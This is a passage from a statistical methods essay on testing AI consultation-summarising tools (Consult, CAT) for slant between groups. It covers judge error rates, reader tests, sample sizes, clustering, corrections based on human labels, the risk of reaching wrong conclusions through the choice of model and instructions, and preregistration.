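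Sensitivity is the share of planted faults that the evaluator catches, and specificity is the share of unaltered items that it leaves alone. Both need separate figures for each side. Suppose an evaluator catches 45 of 50 slanted phrases that belittle supporters but only 30 of 50 that belittle opponents. If a tool belittles each side in 10% of its sentences, the evaluator will find slanted wording against supporters in 9% of sentences and against opponents in 6%, so a tool that treats both sides equally will appear biased against supporters.

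Fifty faults per side are enough to detect a difference that large, but too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If a judge catches 40 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 67% to 89%. Because planted faults tend to be easier to spot than natural ones, the faults should range from blatant to subtle and include some slanted phrases from real summaries.

### Reader tests

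Some faults matter mainly because of the impression they leave on readers, which a reader test can measure. People who have not seen the responses each read one summary and answer a question such as "Out of 100 respondents, how many supported the charge?" The evaluator assigns the summaries at random so readers' own opinions of road charges are balanced between the versions.

Nearly everyone who reads the faithful road-charge summary should answer 60, because the text gives the number. Readers of the summary in which "many" people supported the charge and "many others" opposed it might answer about 50 on average. That could mean the summary favours opponents, but unsure readers also tend to guess near the middle. A mirrored summary, written for a consultation with 40% support, can separate the two explanations. If readers estimate 54% when the truth is 60% and 46% when it is 40%, the errors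 of −6 and +6 average zero, so the wording is vague but not slanted. If they estimate 58% and 50%, the errors of −2 and +10 average +4, which shows a slant towards supporters.

The number of readers needed for each version depends on how much their answers vary. If σ is the standard deviation of the estimates and *d* is the difference to detect, then

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

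The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a three-point difference takes about 390 readers per version.

This question can't detect slanted wording in a text with exact counts, because readers will copy the numbers. The evaluator can instead ask readers which side gave better reasons, or whether the council should go ahead, and compare their answers for two versions of the text that differ only in their verbs.

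### Accuracy for different groups of respondents

The makers of Consult and CAT both tested whether their tools were less accurate for some groups of people. For the consultation on health and disability benefits, the Incubator for AI compared respondents by whether they reported a health condition or disability. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Health condition or disability | F1 | Responses that reviewers changed |
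|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.819 (0.815–0.822) | 27.0% (26.6–27.4%) |
| No | 0.815 (0.806–0.822) | 27.6% (26.7–28.5%) |
| Prefer not to say | 0.808 (0.796–0.819) | 25.8% (24.5–27.0%) |

The first two groups differ in F1 by only 0.004, and the intervals are narrow enough that a disadvantage of more than about 0.01 for disabled people is unlikely.

The Incubator takes overlapping intervals as evidence that performance is about the same, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant, so an evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference itself. In the last column, the intervals for "No" and "Prefer not to say" overlap slightly, yet a direct test of the 1.8-point difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. The Incubator based its intervals on random samples of responses, but one person could answer up to 17 questions, so the real uncertainty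 is probably larger and the difference may be due to chance.

Anchoring could also hide a gap, because Consult's reviewers saw its answers first. If reviewers accept half of the answers they would otherwise have rejected, a six-point accuracy gap between two groups would appear as a three-point gap.

The Department for Transport's test of CAT avoided this problem by using blind human coding. It covered 3,612 responses to three questions and used a regression to predict each response's F1 score from the respondent's age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.001). F1 was about 0.03 higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. Both differences were statistically significant, but the regression estimated 15 differences, so about one would be significant by chance.

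The test is less informative about people who find writing in English difficult. F1 was 0.01 lower for people whose main language wasn't English, with a standard error of 0.02, so the data are compatible with a disadvantage of up to 0.05. The respondents were paid participants from an online research platform. Only seven had no formal qualifications, and only 11 were 70 or older. The department acknowledges these limits and that it did not test for bias in theme generation.

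Neither evaluation compared people with different opinions of the proposal, so neither can rule out a slant against one side. If respondents have ticked "agree" or "disagree", the evaluator could test for this with little extra work by adding that answer to the regression.

Two groups can also have similar F1 scores when the tool makes different kinds of errors on each. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women mention cost, and a tool misses the theme for 5% of the men and wrongly adds it for 5% of the women. Their F1 scores could be almost the same, but the table would show 35% of men and 45% of women mentioning cost. To detect this, the evaluator has to look at each theme separately and record whether the tool added or missed it.

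Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, tested for this kind of error using interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about what parents hoped for their children. In their 2023 preprint, three models labelled machine translations of the interviews using 19 themes, and the researchers compared the labels with those of trained sociologists. They then tested whether each model's errors on each theme were related to characteristics such as refugee status, sex, education and income. They found strong evidence of this on many of the themes for all three models, but on only one theme for small models trained on the sociologists' labels.

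ChatGPT labelled about 91% of the items correctly, but its errors changed the conclusions. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. With ChatGPT's labels, the estimate reversed direction and was no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT also found secular hopes about three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found them 1.2 times as often.

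These results don't contradict the tests of CAT and Consult. Ashwin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, which are far weaker than current models, to interpret translated interviews about subtle ideas. CAT's test used short answers from people who were comfortable taking online surveys. The department also notes that the 2025 version found no consistent pattern across themes, models and groups of people. But the two British evaluations averaged over themes and ignored the direction of errors, so they could have missed the effects Ashwin and colleagues found.

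Ashwin and colleagues argue that it may be better to train a small model on the human labels, since researchers need those labels anyway to check for bias. The argument is weaker for current models, which may be much more accurate than small ones. It also depends on human labels being useful only for training or checking a model, but they can also correct its results.

### How many opinions a test needs

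Suppose a tool really does omit 10% of supporters' opinions and 13% of opponents'. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two omission rates, the number of opinions the evaluator has to check on each side is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This comes to about 1,770 per side. With 300 per side, the evaluator would have about a one in five chance of finding the gap, so "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that there is no gap.

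A swap test needs fewer opinions because it compares each opinion with itself under the other party's label. Suppose the tool omits 8% of opinions under both labels, another 5% only under one party's label, and another 2% only under the other's. The omission rates are again 13% and 10%, but the evaluator needs only about 610 opinions, each tested twice.

These figures assume that whoever checks for omissions never makes a mistake. If a judge has sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, and the true omission rate is *p*, the judge will report omissions at the rate

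$$p \times Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, true rates of 10% and 13% would be measured as 17.0% and 19.1%. The gap shrinks from 3 to 2.1 percentage points, and the required sample size rises to about 5,260 per side.

Larger samples can compensate for this kind of error because it is the same for both sides, but when the error differs between sides, they make a false finding of slant more likely. Suppose the tool omits 10% of opinions on both sides, but the judge's specificity is 0.90 for supporters and 0.87 for opponents, perhaps because opponents write more ironically. The measured omission rates would be 17.0% and 19.7%, a gap of 2.7 points where none exists. With 5,260 opinions per side, the evaluator would find a false but statistically significant slant about 95% of the time.

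The evaluator can estimate specificity for each side with planted faults and unaltered summaries. But distinguishing a specificity of 0.90 from 0.87 (false-alarm rates of 10% and 13%) takes about 1,770 unaltered items per side. The evaluator would need the same number of human-checked items to compare the two sides without a judge.

### Clustering and repeated runs

The formulas also treat every opinion as independent evidence, but a summary often includes or omits several people's opinions together. If the road-charge summary drops the sentence about a charge per mile, it leaves out the views of all ten people who wanted one, but the evaluator has observed only one omission.

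Statisticians describe this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of opinions from one side in each summary and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 50 opinions from each side in a summary and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the required 1,770 opinions per side become about 6,100. Some of the clustering affects both sides equally, for example when a summary is very short. This part cancels out if the evaluator calculates the gap within each summary and then averages the gaps.

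Running the tool again on the same responses is an easy way to get more summaries, but it only reduces the error from the model's randomness. In Steen and Markert's study, the measure of gender bias in invented names was 0.38 for one model. The 95% interval was 0.35 to 0.40 when they resampled the versions of each article, but 0.14 to 0.50 when they resampled the articles themselves. An evaluator who relied on the narrower interval would be far too confident about how the model treats other articles.

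With *C* consultations and *R* runs on each, the standard error of the average slant is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{C \times R}}$$

where σ_C is how much the slant varies between consultations and σ_R is how much it varies between runs. If both are four points, 200 summaries from 10 consultations with 20 runs each give a standard error of 1.3 points. The same number of summaries from 40 consultations with five runs each gives 0.7. A department with a large archive of old consultations should therefore test the tool on many of them a few times.

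### Correcting a judge with human labels

When a judge's errors may differ between the sides, the evaluator can have people check a random sample and use it to correct the judge's totals. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

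Here *ĝ*ᵢ is a prediction of how a person would label opinion *i*, *Y*ᵢ is the person's actual label, *R*ᵢ is 1 if someone labelled the opinion and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the evaluator picked it for human labelling. For an opinion that nobody labelled, the formula gives the prediction. If the evaluator picked one opinion in five, each error in the sample counts five times, because it also stands for four opinions that nobody checked. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) applies a similar correction.

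Take the judge that found a false gap of 2.7 points, and suppose it checked 1,000 opinions on each side. People check a random 200 from each, and in the simplest version the judge's own label (1 for omitted, 0 for included) serves as the prediction:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate according to the judge, all 1,000 | 17.0% | 19.7% |
| Omissions the judge reported in the 200 | 34 | 39 |
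| Omissions people found in the 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Correction | −7.0 points | −9.5 points |
| Corrected omission rate | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The false gap almost disappears. But the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the sample is still too small to rule out a real gap of three points. Using only the 400 human labels would give a margin of about 5.9 points. The judge made the estimate slightly less precise because it reports so many omissions that aren't real.

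Egami and colleagues reduce this problem by training the prediction on the human labels. Only 16 of the 34 supporters' opinions that the judge reported as omitted really were omitted, so the trained prediction for such an opinion would be about 0.47 instead of 1, and the margin of error would fall to about 5.2 points. In their own test on bills from the US Congress, the typical error was 14% smaller than with human labels alone, and 31% smaller when the language model's instructions included five examples.

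In their simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a misinformation detection test, a language model's uncorrected estimate of how common misinformation was had an average error of nine points. With 100 human labels and the correction, the average error was zero.

The guarantee requires every opinion to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The evaluator can check all ten people who want a charge per mile and only a tenth of everyone else, as long as the formula uses the right probabilities. Picking opinions by hand because they look suspicious would break the guarantee. The correction treats the human labels as true, so if the coders share a slant, the corrected figures will have it too.

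### When the choice of model decides the result

An evaluator who uses a language model must choose the model, its version, the wording of the instructions and several settings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices matter. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of such choices, whether intentionally or not. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, with at least five sets of instructions per task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses of the kind "this theme is more common in one group than in the other".

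About 31% of the conclusions were wrong even with the best models, and about 50% were wrong with the smallest. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. So a critic of a consultation tool could probably find a judge that shows a slant, the tool's developer could probably find one that doesn't, and either could publish a respectable-looking evaluation.

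High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee correct conclusions. The risk was greatest when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, as results for a small slant are likely to be.

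Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if it is statistically significant with the model's labels but not with the human labels, or the reverse, so the 31% is not the share of findings that are false. Two nearly identical estimates can count as a disagreement if their p-values are 0.04 and 0.06, and labels from a second group of people might also lead to a different conclusion. They found that accounting for uncertainty in the human labels changed their estimates little. They tested models from the GPT-4o generation or earlier. Newer models may do better, although the gains from larger models had already become small.

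When researchers used only 100 human labels and no model, false positives fell to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also reduced false positives but missed many more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. The worked example shows why, since the margin of error after the correction was larger than the slant the evaluator was looking for.

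### Preregistration

Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the plan for a test before running it. For a test of slant, the plan would name the groups to compare, the consultations, the exact version of the judge and its instructions, the number of opinions, and the rules for excluding any. An evaluator who wants to try several judges can list them all and report every result. Reporting every result matters because if 25 combinations of judge and instructions each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. That chance is lower if the judges make similar mistakes, but still well above 5%.

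The plan should also state the smallest slant that would matter. Suppose a department decides that it can accept a gap of up to three points. If the test finds a gap of one point with a confidence interval from −1 to 3, the department can reasonably approve the tool. If the interval runs from −5 to 7, the department needs more data. Neither result is statistically significant, so without a limit set in advance, a developer could present both as finding "no evidence of bias".

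Preregistration prevents evaluators from choosing a method after seeing which result it gives, but it doesn't make the method accurate. A judge that misreads irony will misread it just as often under a published plan. Evaluators therefore also need to specify in the plan how many randomly chosen opinions people will label blind, and how to use those labels to correct the judge.
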